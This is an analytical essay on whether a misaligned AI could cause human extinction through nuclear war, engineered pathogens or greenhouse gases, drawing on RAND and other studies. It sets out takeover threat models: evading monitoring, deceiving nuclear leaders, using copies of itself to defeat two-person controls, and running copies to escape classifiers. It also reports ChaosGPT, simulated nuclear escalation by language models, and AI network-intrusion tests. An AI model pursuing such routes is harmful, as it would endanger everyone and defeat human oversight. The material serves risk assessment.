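Tonga closed its borders against Covid-19, as American Samoa had against influenza in 1918, and had no outbreak until early 2022, about two years into the pandemic. Its population of 100,000 is much larger than Vermeer's few thousand. The virus probably arrived with aid shipments after a volcanic eruption, so Tonga also shows how hard it is for a small country to do without outside help. In a pandemic that was killing nearly everyone, few ships would come, which would keep the disease out but leave the islanders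 to manage on their own.

An AI would need physical help at every stage. RAND says this help would have to come from people or generally capable robots, and ABC News says that its pandemic scenario still had humans overseeing and carrying out the attack. If the AI relied on human helpers, the disease would be killing them when the AI needed them to go after the most remote survivors.

### Greenhouse gases

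Vermeer also expects ordinary global warming to leave survivors, even if an AI accelerated it. Making the whole planet too hot for people to survive would take gases that trap much more heat than carbon dioxide. Industry can produce such gases in bulk, and they stay in the atmosphere for hundreds or thousands of years. Vermeer estimates that a few hundred million tonnes would be enough, which is less than the amount of plastic the world produces each year.

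RAND calls this malicious geoengineering, which means deliberately altering the climate to do harm. Its report describes the scenario as "a true extinction threat and a potential falsification of our hypothesis", a much stronger claim than any it makes about warheads or disease. But RAND also says it is unclear how AI would be instrumental in bringing it about.

Making enough of these gases would be harder than the comparison with plastic suggests. The plastics industry took decades to reach its present size, and it had customers for its products. The world makes around a million tonnes of similar industrial greenhouse gases a year, so making a few hundred million tonnes would take centuries at the current rate. An AI would have to expand production enormously while hiding its purpose.

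Scientists have detected secret production of a gas before. In 2018, researchers analysing air samples reported that someone was still making CFC-11, which countries had agreed to phase out because it destroys the ozone layer. Later work traced much of it to eastern China, and emissions then fell. The unexplained emissions came to about 13,000 tonnes a year, less than a ten-thousandth of the amount in RAND's scenario. But they had been going on for about five years before anyone reported them, and air sampling can detect a gas only after it has escaped, so governments would need to notice the factories first to prevent a release.

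The danger in RAND's third case comes from a weapon that nobody has built, so climate change as people usually understand it adds little to an AI's ability to cause extinction.

### Combining them

RAND examined each method separately but acknowledged that a capable adversary might combine them. In its example, a pathogen would not need to stay more than 99% lethal if nuclear weapons then struck the remaining population centres. RAND's conclusion that nuclear weapons would not cause extinction therefore applies only to nuclear weapons used alone.

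How much a combination adds depends on whether the same people survive each disaster. Suppose two disasters each kill 99.99% of people. If surviving one has no bearing on surviving the other, only 80 people are left:

8,000,000,000 × 0.0001 × 0.0001 = 80

If exactly the same people survive both disease and bombing, 800,000 are left. The real number would be somewhere in between. Living on a remote island helps against both, so many of the same people would survive each attack, unless the second targeted the refuges from the first.

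The authors also suggest that survivors might die out later because a small, poor population would be more vulnerable to the next natural catastrophe. *Extinction of the human species*, a review of causes scholars consider plausible, notes that some past cataclysms might have wiped out humans if they had happened now. But Snyder-Beattie, Ord and Bonsall (2019) estimated from humanity's long survival that natural causes almost certainly have less than a 1 in 14,000 chance of ending the species in any given year. People lived in small groups for most of that time, so the estimate is a reasonable guide for a small group of survivors. Over a thousand years, it implies a risk of no more than about 7%.

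### The four things an AI would need

RAND concluded that an AI would need four things to cause human extinction: the goal of doing so, control over key physical systems, the ability to persuade people to help while hiding its actions, and the ability to keep going without human support. Vermeer says that an AI lacking any of the four would fail. He also thinks it plausible that someone could create an AI with all four, perhaps unintentionally.

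A person can give an AI the objective of killing everyone. In April 2023 an anonymous user set up ChaosGPT, an agent built on OpenAI's GPT-4, and told it to destroy humanity. It looked up the most destructive nuclear weapons, posted about them on Twitter and got no further. It met only one of the four requirements, having the objective.

A misaligned AI could also adopt the objective of killing everyone as a step towards some other goal, for instance if it expected people to keep interfering. RAND's first requirement has to include such cases, or it would exclude much of what people fear from misalignment.

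Yudkowsky and Soares go further and expect a powerful AI to kill everyone as a side effect of pursuing its own aims. *Unfalsifiable stories of doom* (Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu, 2025) describes this position to argue against it. RAND is probably right that extinction could not happen by accident in any of its three scenarios. But an AI powerful enough to kill everyone incidentally, by remaking the planet for its own use, would have little need for human missiles or viruses.

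Existing dangers would help an AI most with the second requirement. Warheads, laboratories and chemical plants already exist, so an AI would have to gain control of them but not build them. RAND expects nuclear weapons, the only one of the three threats that is ready to use, to leave survivors. A pathogen or the gases would be more likely to kill everyone, but no known pathogen could do so and no stockpile of the gases is nearly large enough. An AI would still have to make either one, though much of the equipment and knowledge already exists.

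The dangers humans pose to themselves would help an AI less with persuasion and concealment. Governments and scientists watch for signs of nuclear attack, unusual outbreaks and banned gases, and an AI would have to evade that monitoring. However, it would not need to deceive leaders for long if they had only minutes to decide whether an attack was real, and an engineered disease might at first pass for a natural one.

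Using these weapons would make the last requirement harder to meet. The RAND report says that after enough deaths, the infrastructure AI currently depends on "would almost certainly shut down". The AI would then have to track down isolated survivors while its own supply of electricity and spare parts was failing.

Multiplying the probabilities of the four requirements could understate the chance of meeting them all, because one general advance in planning and robotics might meet several at once. If each had a 50% chance of being met, the chance of meeting all four would be about 6% if they were independent, but 50% if they were always met together. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) reports that the 2026 International AI Safety Report found that today's systems could not cause a loss of control. To do so, they would have to get much better at long-term autonomous planning, hiding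 their actions, evading oversight, gaining access to real-world systems and resisting shutdown. Several of these abilities overlap with RAND's requirements, and an AI that became much better at planning would probably also become better at hiding its actions.

Sienicki and Sienicki reject a single multiplication for a different reason. They argue that the same factor can matter a great deal in one scenario and hardly at all in another. Their conditions for existential risk from an autonomous AI include weak human safeguards, which RAND does not list separately. Whether an AI could meet RAND's second and third requirements depends partly on those safeguards, so the same AI might succeed against a careless government but fail against a careful one.

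### Routes that nobody has thought of

RAND examined only three dangers, all of which people already know about. Critics object that an AI far more capable than humans would have no reason to limit itself to them. In 1935, even the best physicists could not have explained how to destroy a city with one bomb. Scientists discovered nuclear fission at the end of 1938, and the United States destroyed Hiroshima less than seven years later.

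RAND's own work lends some support to this objection. Its three researchers set out to study climate change and identified a far deadlier form of it than the one governments negotiate over. Biologists published their major warning about mirror bacteria only in December 2024. People are still adding to the list of threats, so it is probably incomplete.

The usual reply is that nobody can check a claim about unknown routes. Barnett and colleagues make a similar complaint about Yudkowsky and Soares's account of what AIs will want, arguing that a theory is "functionally unfalsifiable" if its only testable predictions are about future superintelligent systems. The complaint applies at least as well to methods of killing. Whatever obstacle RAND identifies, a critic can answer that a sufficiently intelligent AI would find a way round it, and no evidence could count against that answer.

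People on both sides of the debate recognise that extinction scenarios lack detail. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* criticises the literature for describing extinction risks vaguely, with few step-by-step accounts of how today's systems could become a catastrophic threat. Jacob Coxon, who resigned from Anthropic in 2026 over what he saw as irresponsible AI development, wrote that it was "very difficult to convey specific scenarios", according to ABC News. In the same article, Juan Andrés Guerrero-Saade, a security researcher who sits on an OpenAI advisory council, dismisses the doomsday arguments as "sci-fi".

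This reply is a good reason to distrust anyone who is confident that an unknown route exists. It is not a reason to assume that there isn't one. RAND's hypothesis has a similar weakness, since no amount of failed searching could confirm that nobody will ever describe a convincing scenario. The two sides are really disagreeing about the second term of this sum:

P(success) = P(a known route works) + P(no known route works, but an unknown one does)

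RAND's evidence is almost entirely about the first term. The study should reassure a reader who puts the second term at 1%, but a reader who puts it at 90% could accept all its findings and remain just as worried.

Yudkowsky and Soares defend a high figure by comparing AI to a chess program. A beginner cannot predict a strong program's moves but can be sure of losing to it. That confidence comes from a long record of games, but no such record exists for AI against humanity. Chess also gives both players equal pieces, whereas an AI would start with far fewer physical resources than humanity has. Even a very strong chess program will lose to a competent player if it gives up enough pieces at the start.

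Researchers can test part of the claim in narrower fields by checking whether AI finds dangers that experts have missed. In 2024, a Google system called Big Sleep found a previously unknown security flaw in SQLite, one of the most widely used database programs. That makes it harder to argue that AI could never discover a new kind of attack. It is weaker evidence about extinction, because an attacker can exploit a software flaw from a computer, while killing people on remote islands takes physical action.

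RAND's four requirements apply more broadly than the cases it examined. An AI with a new kind of weapon would still have to reach people who were hiding from it, and would still need power and repairs until everyone was dead. The clearest exception would be a technology that let an AI build and maintain its own industry without human help. This would meet two of the requirements by giving the AI control of physical systems and the ability to keep them running without people.

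## Do existing weapons and dangers make the task easier for an AI?

Existing weapons and dangers probably make it easier for an AI to cause civilisational collapse, but help it much less with human extinction. They matter most for an AI that is capable enough to exploit them but could not overpower humanity by its own means.

### The case that they help

The first atomic bombs cost the United States more than $20 billion in 2023 prices, according to the physicist Michael Nielsen's *Notes on the Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2023). Most of the money was spent producing plutonium and enriched uranium. An AI that wanted its own arsenal would have to build a similar industry without anyone stopping it. It would not need that industry if it could get states to fire the weapons they already have and pay to maintain.

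Existing weapons also prove that destruction on this scale is possible. Admiral William Leahy, President Truman's chief of staff and a former teacher of physics and chemistry, told Truman that the atomic bomb would never go off. The bombing of Hiroshima settled the question for every government. But this proof helps an AI less than the weapons themselves do, because an AI trained on human writing starts out knowing what people have achieved, and no one has shown how to cause human extinction.

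An AI might not need to control any weapons if it could deceive one nuclear state into believing that another was about to attack, because the two governments could then use their own weapons against each other. In a RAND article republished by the World Economic Forum (2018), the nuclear security specialist Edward Geist warned that new AI capabilities "might make people think they're going to lose if they hesitate." A country that believed a rival had located all its missiles might fire them before they could be destroyed, even if the rival's surveillance did not work. *Military Artificial Intelligence as a Contributor to Global Catastrophic Risk* (Maas, Lucero-Matteucci and Cooke, 2023) analyses six hypothetical scenarios in which AI makes nuclear escalation more likely.

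People have often stopped false alarms from escalating. Parke (2023), who leads a campaign to abolish nuclear weapons, points out that in many near misses someone trusted their own judgement over a machine's output, as Petrov did in 1983. That safeguard would be weaker if an AI had also written the intelligence summary that an officer used to check the warning. Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026), in *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*, note that seven of the nine nuclear states have said in some form that humans will stay in control of decisions to use nuclear weapons. Those statements cover the decision, but AI systems could still shape the assessments and options that leaders see.

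A society weakened by one disaster might also be less able to resist the next. Sienicki and Sienicki describe how damaged communications slow an emergency response, which delays repairs to the communications. A country could still have its engineers and equipment but be unable to get them where they were needed. Kaj Sotala (2018), in *Some conceptual highlights from "Disjunctive Scenarios of Catastrophic AI Risk"*, adds that an AI that attacked too early and killed hundreds of millions of people could leave institutions less able to contain the next AI.

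A first disaster could also make people more alert. Governments that had just survived an attack by an AI would probably shut down similar systems. The argument from weakened societies is therefore stronger when nobody blames AI for the first disaster, such as a war that states started themselves.

### The vulnerable world hypothesis

*The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), by Nick Bostrom, a philosopher then at Oxford, is the best-known general account of how technology could leave civilisation exposed. It starts with the physicist Leo Szilard, who thought of the nuclear chain reaction in 1933. Nuclear bombs turned out to need several kilograms of material that is very hard to make. Bostrom asks what would have happened if anyone could have made a bomb from a piece of glass, a metal object and a battery.

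In his "easy nukes" story, governments cannot keep the secret for long, because other scientists would discover it. They cannot get rid of all the glass and metal either. Sooner or later people destroy cities for revenge or extortion, or just to see what happens. Civilisation survives only under extreme surveillance, if at all.

The hypothesis is that continued technological development will at some point produce capabilities that make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless the world leaves what Bostrom calls the "semi-anarchic default condition". This condition has three features:

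- States cannot reliably stop individuals or small groups from doing things that almost everyone condemns.
- Countries have no reliable way to solve global problems together when their vital interests conflict.
- People have many different motives, and a few would destroy civilisation even at great cost to themselves.

Bostrom calls those few people the "apocalyptic residual". He thinks they plausibly make up more than one person in a million, which would be over 8,000 people today. If each of them could destroy a city, civilisation could not last, even though none of them could destroy civilisation alone. He defines devastation as anything at least as bad as the death of 15% of the world's population, or a drop of more than half in world economic output for over a decade. That is worse than the 10% threshold for a global catastrophe but far short of extinction.

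Bostrom does not say whether the hypothesis is true, but he thinks it would be unreasonable to be confident that it is false. Nielsen contrasts it with a "Friendly World Hypothesis", the view that such capabilities are very unlikely ever to appear. He also points out that the answer depends on more than the laws of nature. For instance, whether a new virus could cause a pandemic depends on what people's immune systems have already been exposed to. The world could therefore become more vulnerable without anyone inventing a new weapon.

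The economist Robin Hanson doubts that technology is making the world more vulnerable to small groups. In *Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, Hanson (2018) writes that he has never seen a data series showing such a trend for guns, bombs, poisons, germs or computer hacking. He quotes Anders Sandberg, an Oxford researcher who looked for one and found no strong trend. Sandberg estimates that nuclear weapons and the AK-47 rifle offer about the same killing power per dollar, and says the heavier weapons need large support teams. Hanson also worries that planning around extreme cases leads to bad policy, and that Bostrom says too little about the dangers of the powerful governments he thinks the world might need.

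Hanson is right to ask for data, and the lack of a trend is good evidence that lone attackers have not become much deadlier so far. It is weaker evidence about AI. Cost matters to an attacker who has to buy or build a weapon, but not to one who steals it, as a reader pointed out under Hanson's post. An AI might also be able to do the work of a large support team.

### What changes when an AI joins the possible users

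Adding one more dangerous user to a world that already has thousands would change very little. Similarly, Bostrom estimates that for weapons that anyone could build, halving the "apocalyptic residual" (the people willing to use them to devastate civilisation) would cut the risk by only 5 or 10%. The effect is small because nobody knows whether devastating civilisation would take one willing user, a thousand or a million. Suppose the number needed could fall anywhere within a range of three to six powers of ten, with each power equally likely. Halving the residual changes its size by log₁₀ 2, or about 0.3 of a power of ten, which is 5 to 10% of that range. Doubling the residual would add about as much risk as halving it removes.

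Very few people can use nuclear arsenals, and none of them seems to want everyone dead. An AI with access to an arsenal could be the first user willing to kill everyone. Going from no such users to one would matter far more than going from 8,000 to 8,001.

A misaligned AI might also get help from copies of itself. Militaries often require two people to carry out a step in handling or launching nuclear weapons, on the assumption that two officers are unlikely to turn traitor together. Two copies of the same AI would probably have the same goals, so using them in both roles would provide much less protection.

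Even without copies, an AI might need fewer human helpers than a person would. AI Impacts' *Arguments for AI x-risk from catastrophic tools* observes that large projects have always needed many workers, which holds back any project that most people would refuse to join or would try to stop. Nielsen (2025), in *ASI existential risk*, describes the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo, whose leaders wanted to bring about the apocalypse. By the mid-1990s it had more than 10,000 recruits, some of them trained scientists, but most members did not know about its weapons programme. Its attacks killed dozens of people. An AI that could do such a group's work alone would not have to recruit anyone or hide its purpose from followers. The main counterarguments, also given by AI Impacts, are that nobody knows how strong this effect would be and that AI would speed up work on defences too.

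Nielsen thinks people worry too much about whether AI escapes human control, because the destructive power AI provides would be dangerous in anyone's hands. This argument is persuasive for a cheap weapon that thousands of people could make, but less so for nuclear arsenals, whose owners have had them for decades and have good reasons not to start a war they would not survive.

### Insiders and outsiders

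Humans' ability to destroy themselves would not prove that a cleverer AI could destroy them. Humans certainly can start a large nuclear war, but only a few people have authority over nuclear weapons, and their power comes from their position, which a cleverer AI would not necessarily hold. It is also doubtful that humans could cause their own extinction, since even in the worst famine models about a billion people survive.

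Sotala notes that anyone authorised to control a nuclear power's arsenal could start a third world war without superhuman intelligence. Almost nobody else could start one, however intelligent they were. Szilard, for example, foresaw the atomic bomb before almost anyone, yet he needed Einstein's help to get President Roosevelt's attention. He later argued for demonstrating the bomb over an unpopulated area, but the government used it on cities.

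A 2015 plane crash shows how much an insider's position can matter. A Germanwings co-pilot locked the captain out of the cockpit and flew an airliner into the French Alps, killing the other 149 people on board. A passenger with the same intention would first have had to get through the cockpit door. Airlines had strengthened those doors after the September 2001 attacks to keep hijackers out, and the stronger door also prevented the captain from getting back in.

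To use existing nuclear warheads, an AI outside the command system would have to get past isolated networks, launch codes and the officers who carry out orders. An AI inside the system would start with some of the access that an outsider would have to gain. Whether existing weapons help an AI therefore depends largely on how much authority humans have given it.

An AI could become an insider in several ways. Sotala suggests that its owners might give it freedom to act because of competition, or because they were confident it was safe. It might even be in control while officially giving only advice, since few employees would risk their jobs by ignoring advice that had never been wrong. Sienicki and Sienicki add that a system's technical access may go beyond its formal permissions, and that the system can influence whoever has the authority to decide.

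Nielsen cites the Soviet Union's Dead Hand system as evidence that governments will delegate even nuclear decisions to machines. He says it was designed to launch a nuclear strike automatically if the Soviet leadership was killed, but by most accounts a small crew in a bunker still had to approve the launch. The case suggests that a government under enough pressure might automate most of the launch process, but that even the Soviet leadership hesitated to remove people entirely.

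Human insiders also have limited authority. A president who orders a nuclear strike relies on officers to carry it out, and they might refuse an order that made no sense. An AI that advised the president would face the same obstacle, unless it also influenced the officers or had replaced them.

### Would an AI fear retaliation?

Nuclear deterrence depends on each side being able to hit back after an attack. Bostrom writes that by the mid-1960s both superpowers had forces that could survive a first strike, especially missiles on submarines that the other side could not find. Before then, American war plans had leaned much more towards striking first in a crisis. He also imagines a "safe first strike" scenario, in which submarines were easy to track and missile launches were hard to detect. Whichever side struck first might then escape almost unharmed, and fear alone could push both towards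 war.

Some people expect AI to let a country threaten others without fearing retaliation. According to Lawfare, Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, predicts that superintelligent AI will use sensors to find an enemy's nuclear weapons and billions of tiny drones to disable them.

Until that happens, nuclear arsenals could hinder an AI seeking to rule the world. *The Manhattan Trap* (2025) argues that superintelligence would give a state a decisive military advantage only if it undermined other nuclear powers' ability to threaten retaliation. A misaligned AI seeking takeover would face much the same obstacle. Existing weapons might still help an AI seeking only destruction.

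An AI could be deterred without having emotions if retaliation would destroy computers it needed to reach its goal. But the threat would work only if people knew the AI was responsible and were able to destroy something it needed. Neither condition would hold at first if an AI secretly provoked a war between the United States and Russia, because the two countries would retaliate against each other. Deterrence would also fail against an AI whose goal did not require it to survive the war.

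The human leaders in that example would still fear retaliation. To overcome that fear, the AI would have to convince them that the other side would attack regardless, so that waiting seemed more dangerous than striking.

Experiments with language models give early evidence about how AI systems respond to nuclear threats. In *AI Arms and Influence*, Kenneth Payne (2026) had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of rival nuclear states in 21 simulated crises. On each turn, each model predicted its opponent's move, announced what it intended to do, and privately chose an action that could differ from its announcement. Both sides acted at the same time.

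Threats more often led the other side to escalate than to give way. Strategic nuclear attacks were rare, but Payne found that the taboo against nuclear weapons did not stop the models from escalating. No model surrendered or withdrew, though some reduced their level of violence. One model that seemed passive in open-ended games became willing to launch a strategic nuclear attack when it faced a deadline and would otherwise lose.

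These results suggest that designers should not assume that AI systems will be as cautious as human leaders. They are weaker evidence about whether a real AI could be deterred, because the only consequence for a model that started a nuclear war was that the game ended. People are probably also bolder in a game than presidents are in a real crisis.

Jensen and colleagues found less aggression with a different experimental design. They wrote 151 scenarios on nuclear policy, about half of them crises, and asked eight models to recommend one option from a fixed list. In the crises, 8% to 23% of answers, depending on the model, recommended threatening or using nuclear weapons. No model recommended using them in more than 2% of its answers. But when the researchers asked a model the same question five times, it gave the same answer every time for only 43% of the crisis prompts. An inconsistent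 adviser is also dangerous, because deterrence works best when each side can predict how the other will respond.

### The case that they make no difference

Governments guard nuclear weapons and the most dangerous pathogens more closely than almost anything else. A weak AI would probably fail to get them, and might reveal its intentions by trying. RAND found that using the nuclear arsenals would leave survivors, so an AI that obtained them would still need something more to cause extinction.

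A much more capable AI could perhaps make what it needed itself. Yudkowsky and Soares expect a superintelligence to understand biology well enough to design new organisms and build factories that copy themselves. An AI with those abilities would gain little from existing missiles.

Understanding AI's *The case for AI doom isn't very convincing* questions whether intelligence alone would give an AI such powers. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that some systems are too complex for anyone, however clever, to predict in detail. The article argues that this claim is in tension with the idea that an AI could quickly invent life forms that do what it wants. If living things are that hard to predict, an AI would have to experiment, which takes time and laboratories and might attract attention.

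This objection makes AI look less dangerous overall, but it makes existing weapons more important. If an AI would struggle to invent its own means of destruction, such as self-replicating factories, it would have more reason to use the missiles and laboratories that humans have already built.

A middle possibility is that an AI improves on human weapons. *AI and Cheap Weapons* suggests that AI might undermine security more by discovering cheaper and deadlier weapons than by operating existing ones. Such an AI would still benefit from human science and laboratories, though it might have no use for existing warheads.

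### A threshold model

A simple model can show when existing dangers would matter. Suppose an attempt succeeds if the AI's capability exceeds a certain threshold, where capability includes the AI's access and authority as well as its intelligence. Sotala's account suggests something similar, since he notes that how good an AI would have to be at biological attack depends on how good the world is at biological defence. Existing dangers lower the threshold from T₀ to T₁, so the chance of success becomes:

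P(success) = P(capability > T₀) + P(T₁ < capability ≤ T₀)

The first term covers AIs that would succeed even without the dangers humans have already created, and the second covers those that succeed only because of them. All the numbers below are invented.

If 30% of the AIs that make an attempt would succeed without existing weapons and dangers, and another 20% would succeed only with them, these dangers raise the chance of success from 30% to 50%. If the figures are 90% and 5%, the chance rises from 90% to 95%. This increase is much smaller, but it halves humanity's chance of defeating the attempt, from 10% to 5%, so even someone who expects a powerful AI to win has some reason to care about the weapons.

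To see which AIs benefit most, suppose an AI needs a capability score of 100 to succeed without existing dangers and 80 to succeed with them. Suppose also that the scores of the AIs that make an attempt are normally distributed around some average, with a standard deviation of 15.

| Average capability | Success without existing dangers | Success with them |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | Under 0.1% | 2% |
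| 90 | 25% | 75% |
| 150 | Over 99.9% | Over 99.9% |

Existing dangers add 50 percentage points for AIs of middling capability, about two for weak ones and almost nothing for strong ones. "Middling" here means close to the thresholds, so a middling AI could still be far better than any human at many tasks.

The same result holds without a sharp threshold. Sienicki and Sienicki use a smooth S-shaped curve, the logistic function, to illustrate how several risk factors might combine, though they stress that it is not fitted to any data. If the chance of success followed that curve, a small reduction in difficulty would raise that chance in proportion to *p*(1 − *p*), where *p* is the chance beforehand. This product is 0.25 when *p* is 50%, but only about 0.01 when *p* is 1% or 99%.

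The thresholds also depend on the outcome. Existing weapons could greatly lower the threshold for civilisational collapse, because a large nuclear war might do most of the damage, but they might barely lower the threshold for extinction. After the war, an AI would still have to find scattered survivors and keep itself running without human industry. An AI capable of that could probably cause extinction without the missiles. Suppose extinction took a score of 200 without existing dangers and 198 with them. The AIs averaging 90 would have practically no chance either way. Even for a group averaging 199, existing dangers would raise the chance of success by only about five percentage points. The gap between the thresholds would be wider if human laboratories gave an AI most of what it needed to make a pathogen that could reach nearly everyone.

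The model takes as given which AIs make an attempt, but their capability depends on when they choose to act. An AI with no rivals could wait until it was almost sure to succeed, and by then existing weapons would add little. Sotala points out that an AI with rivals might act sooner, even with a poor chance of success, because another AI could act first and its own chances would be even worse later. He imagines a series of such "desperate" AIs doing catastrophic damage before people contain them. These AIs would be more likely to have middling capability, the level at which human weapons make the most difference.

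Existing weapons might also encourage an AI to try. Suppose an AI has a 25% chance of success and a 20% chance of trying, for a total risk of 5%. If weapons tripled its chance of success to 75%, and the better odds doubled its chance of trying to 40%, the total risk would rise sixfold to 30%.

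## How much access to these dangers do AI systems have now?

AI systems can now break into some well-protected computer networks and give people useful help with dangerous biology. As far as is publicly known, they do not control nuclear weapons. Most of the evidence comes from people misusing AI, or from tests in which researchers told an AI to attack something. There is much less evidence about AIs going beyond their instructions, which matters most for misalignment.

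### Biology

Language models outperform most specialists on some written questions about laboratory work. The Virology Capabilities Test covers how to fix experiments that have gone wrong. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) reports that virologists got 22.1% of the questions within their own specialties right, while the leading model got 43.8%. Claude Mythos 5.1, released in September 2026, scored 58% on an updated version of the test, according to its safety document, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026).

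Models can also help beginners, at least with work done on a computer. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) compared novices who had AI with novices who had only the internet on eight sets of biology tasks. The study recruited 47 people with scientific training and ten without. The novices with AI were about four times as accurate as those with only the internet. The models often did better alone than the novices did with their help, so some novices were not using them as effectively as they could have.

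The largest test in a real laboratory found a much smaller effect. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports on 153 people with little or no laboratory experience who were given eight weeks in a fully equipped laboratory in Massachusetts. A random 77 of them could use the best models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the filters for dangerous requests turned off, and the other 76 had the internet but no AI. Everyone worked without human guidance on tasks that together resemble building a virus from its genetic sequence. The virus they used doesn't cause disease.

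Four people with AI (5.2%) completed the three core tasks, compared with five without it (6.6%). The AI group did better at growing cells, where 68.8% succeeded against 55.3%, though the difference narrowly missed statistical significance. Combining all the tasks, the researchers estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely. The plausible range was 0.74 to 2.62, so AI might have cut the success rate by about a quarter or more than doubled it.

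The models often suggested the wrong genetic sequences and materials, and novices had trouble spotting the mistakes. Both groups rated YouTube more helpful than any single AI model, probably because laboratory technique is easier to copy from a video than from written instructions.

The trial does not rule out a substantial effect. So few people finished that it had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. Specialists and experienced forecasters had expected 27% of the AI group to finish and 12% of the others. The models it tested are also more than a year old. On the other hand, participants did not have to find a laboratory and materials or carry out the whole process from beginning to end, as a real attacker would.

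Newer studies have not filled the gap. The AI developer Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (November 2026) describes a study in which participants wrote laboratory plans and a specialist scored them against 14 requirements. Nobody tried the plans in a laboratory, and the result was not statistically significant.

AI may help trained scientists more than novices, because the scientists can recognise its errors. Anthropic asked specialists to rate how much Mythos 5.1 helped them plan a biological attack, on a scale from 0 (nothing beyond a textbook or a simple web search) to 4 (the insight of a world-leading expert). The biologists' median rating was 2, the score for saving an expert meaningful time. They also found figures wrong by a factor of ten or more, and guesses that the model had presented as facts.

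In a separate exercise, Anthropic had biologists work with AI specialists for 16 hours on plans to protect a crop from an engineered disease. Graders could not reliably tell the plans of plant disease specialists from those of general microbiologists. Seven of the nine participants thought the task would have been impossible without the AI model. AI therefore seems able to make up for some missing expertise in planning, though nobody tested these plans in a laboratory either.

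Anthropic uses two thresholds for biological and chemical weapons. A model reaches the lower one if it could significantly help people with basic scientific training make and use a known type of weapon, and Anthropic treats Mythos 5.1 as having reached it. A model reaches the higher one if it could replace the rare experts needed to create a new weapon. Anthropic judged, with some uncertainty, that Mythos 5.1 had not reached that threshold. In June, it had said the same judgement was much less clear for an earlier model, Mythos 5, than for the models before it. Anthropic also wrote that, without safeguards, Mythos 5 "can significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors."

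The higher threshold matters more for extinction, because no known pathogen could kill everyone. Anthropic has a commercial interest in the answer, and its conclusion depends heavily on the opinions of experts it chose.

All these studies are about AI helping people. An AI acting for itself would also need some way to do the physical work. In *ABC-Bench* (2026), an OpenAI model, o4-mini, wrote a procedure and ran it on a laboratory robot, which joined pieces of DNA. This is one routine step, and an AI would have to complete many more before it had a working pathogen, let alone one that could reach nearly everyone. Laboratory robots also still depend on people to load materials and fix faults.

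### How well do the biological safeguards work?

Developers have added safeguards aimed mainly at human misuse. Anthropic runs separate programs, called classifiers, that check conversations and block dangerous ones. It also limits the less restricted version of its best model to vetted users and tries to prevent anyone from stealing the model.

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) describes five cases in which scientists used Claude for research that could also support biological weapons. The scientists were working from regions where Anthropic does not offer its service, and the company does not claim that any of them intended harm.

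The classifiers worked best in the first two cases. In one, they blocked requests for help with a grant application that proposed making a mosquito-borne virus spread more easily and evade immunity. Anthropic banned the accounts, but the operator of the platform behind the requests returned within days and began sending other companies' models the questions that Claude would refuse. In the other, a researcher planning experiments on bird flu could get answers only from Anthropic's weakest models, which gave mostly clerical help.

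The other three projects went ahead largely unhindered. In about an hour, Claude Opus 5 wrote one user an entire grant application on how pox viruses evade the immune system. The classifiers allowed it because the stated aim was to weaken the virus. The remaining two involved toxins with possible medical uses. Anthropic concluded that classifiers alone cannot separate helpful from harmful research when both need the same knowledge, and that it should offer its most advanced biological capabilities only to users it has vetted.

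One company's safeguards also do little about other companies' models. Anthropic says that several Chinese developers have trained their own models on Claude's answers, and that its safeguards do not carry over to those models. A misaligned AI might also avoid the classifiers by running a copy of itself on computers its developer does not control.

### Computer networks and infrastructure

AI has become much better at breaking into computer networks in 2026. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, measures this by having models try to take over simulated networks without human help. In April, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to take over The Last Ones, a simulated network of a small and weakly defended company. It succeeded in three of ten attempts.

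AISI then built harder networks. It had security specialists review the design of the hardest, Zero Energy, and did not deliberately leave a way in. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (1 December 2026) reports that both OpenAI models took over the network in every completed run, while the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol never did.

| Simulated network | Model | Successful runs |
|---|---|---|
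| The Last Ones (weakly defended company) | Claude Mythos Preview, April | 3 of 10 |
| The Last Ones | Claude Mythos Preview, later version | 6 of 10 |
| Cooling Tower (industrial control system) | Claude Mythos Preview, later version | 3 of 10 |
| Zero Energy (well-protected company) | GPT-5.6 Sol | None |
| Zero Energy | GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 |
| Zero Energy | GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 |

GPT-6 Astra has only 11 runs because an unrelated technical fault stopped the twelfth, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests* (2026). GPT-6.2 Astra's twelve successes in twelve runs are good evidence that its true success rate under these conditions is above about 78%, since a model with a lower rate would have less than a 5% chance of succeeding every time. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) reports that the quickest run took 5 hours and 18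 minutes and cost about $50 in computing.

The test was easier than a real attack because AISI had turned off the models' safeguards against hacking, no security team was there to notice an intruder, and a setup mistake gave the models some extra access at the start.

The lack of safeguards matters most when judging the risk of human misuse, because the public version should refuse such requests. Those safeguards are less reassuring about a misaligned AI, which might get around them or be running somewhere without them. The absence of defenders matters for both risks, because a real security team might have spotted the intrusion during those five hours and disconnected the affected computers.

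GPT-6 Astra did less well against real products. The security company Irregular asked it to find unknown flaws in real software and hardware. In Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, the model succeeded on 63% of the easy challenges and 39% of the hard ones, up from 14% and 17% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Neither model solved any of the most difficult challenges.

### From a company network to a power grid or a weapon

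Zero Energy imitates a company's computers, and a model succeeds by taking control of them. Shutting down a national grid would mean taking over many organisations with different equipment, then keeping the power off while engineers tried to restore it. In December 2015, hackers cut electricity to about 225,000 customers in Ukraine after months of preparation. Engineers went to the substations, operated the switches by hand and restored power within about six hours.

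However, AI systems have some ability to attack industrial equipment. Claude Mythos Preview took over AISI's simulated industrial control system in three of ten attempts, according to *Claude Mythos Solves 32-Step AISI Hack In 6 Of 10 Attempts*. An attack that damaged large transformers could also cause a much longer outage than the one in Ukraine, because replacements can take a year or more to arrive.

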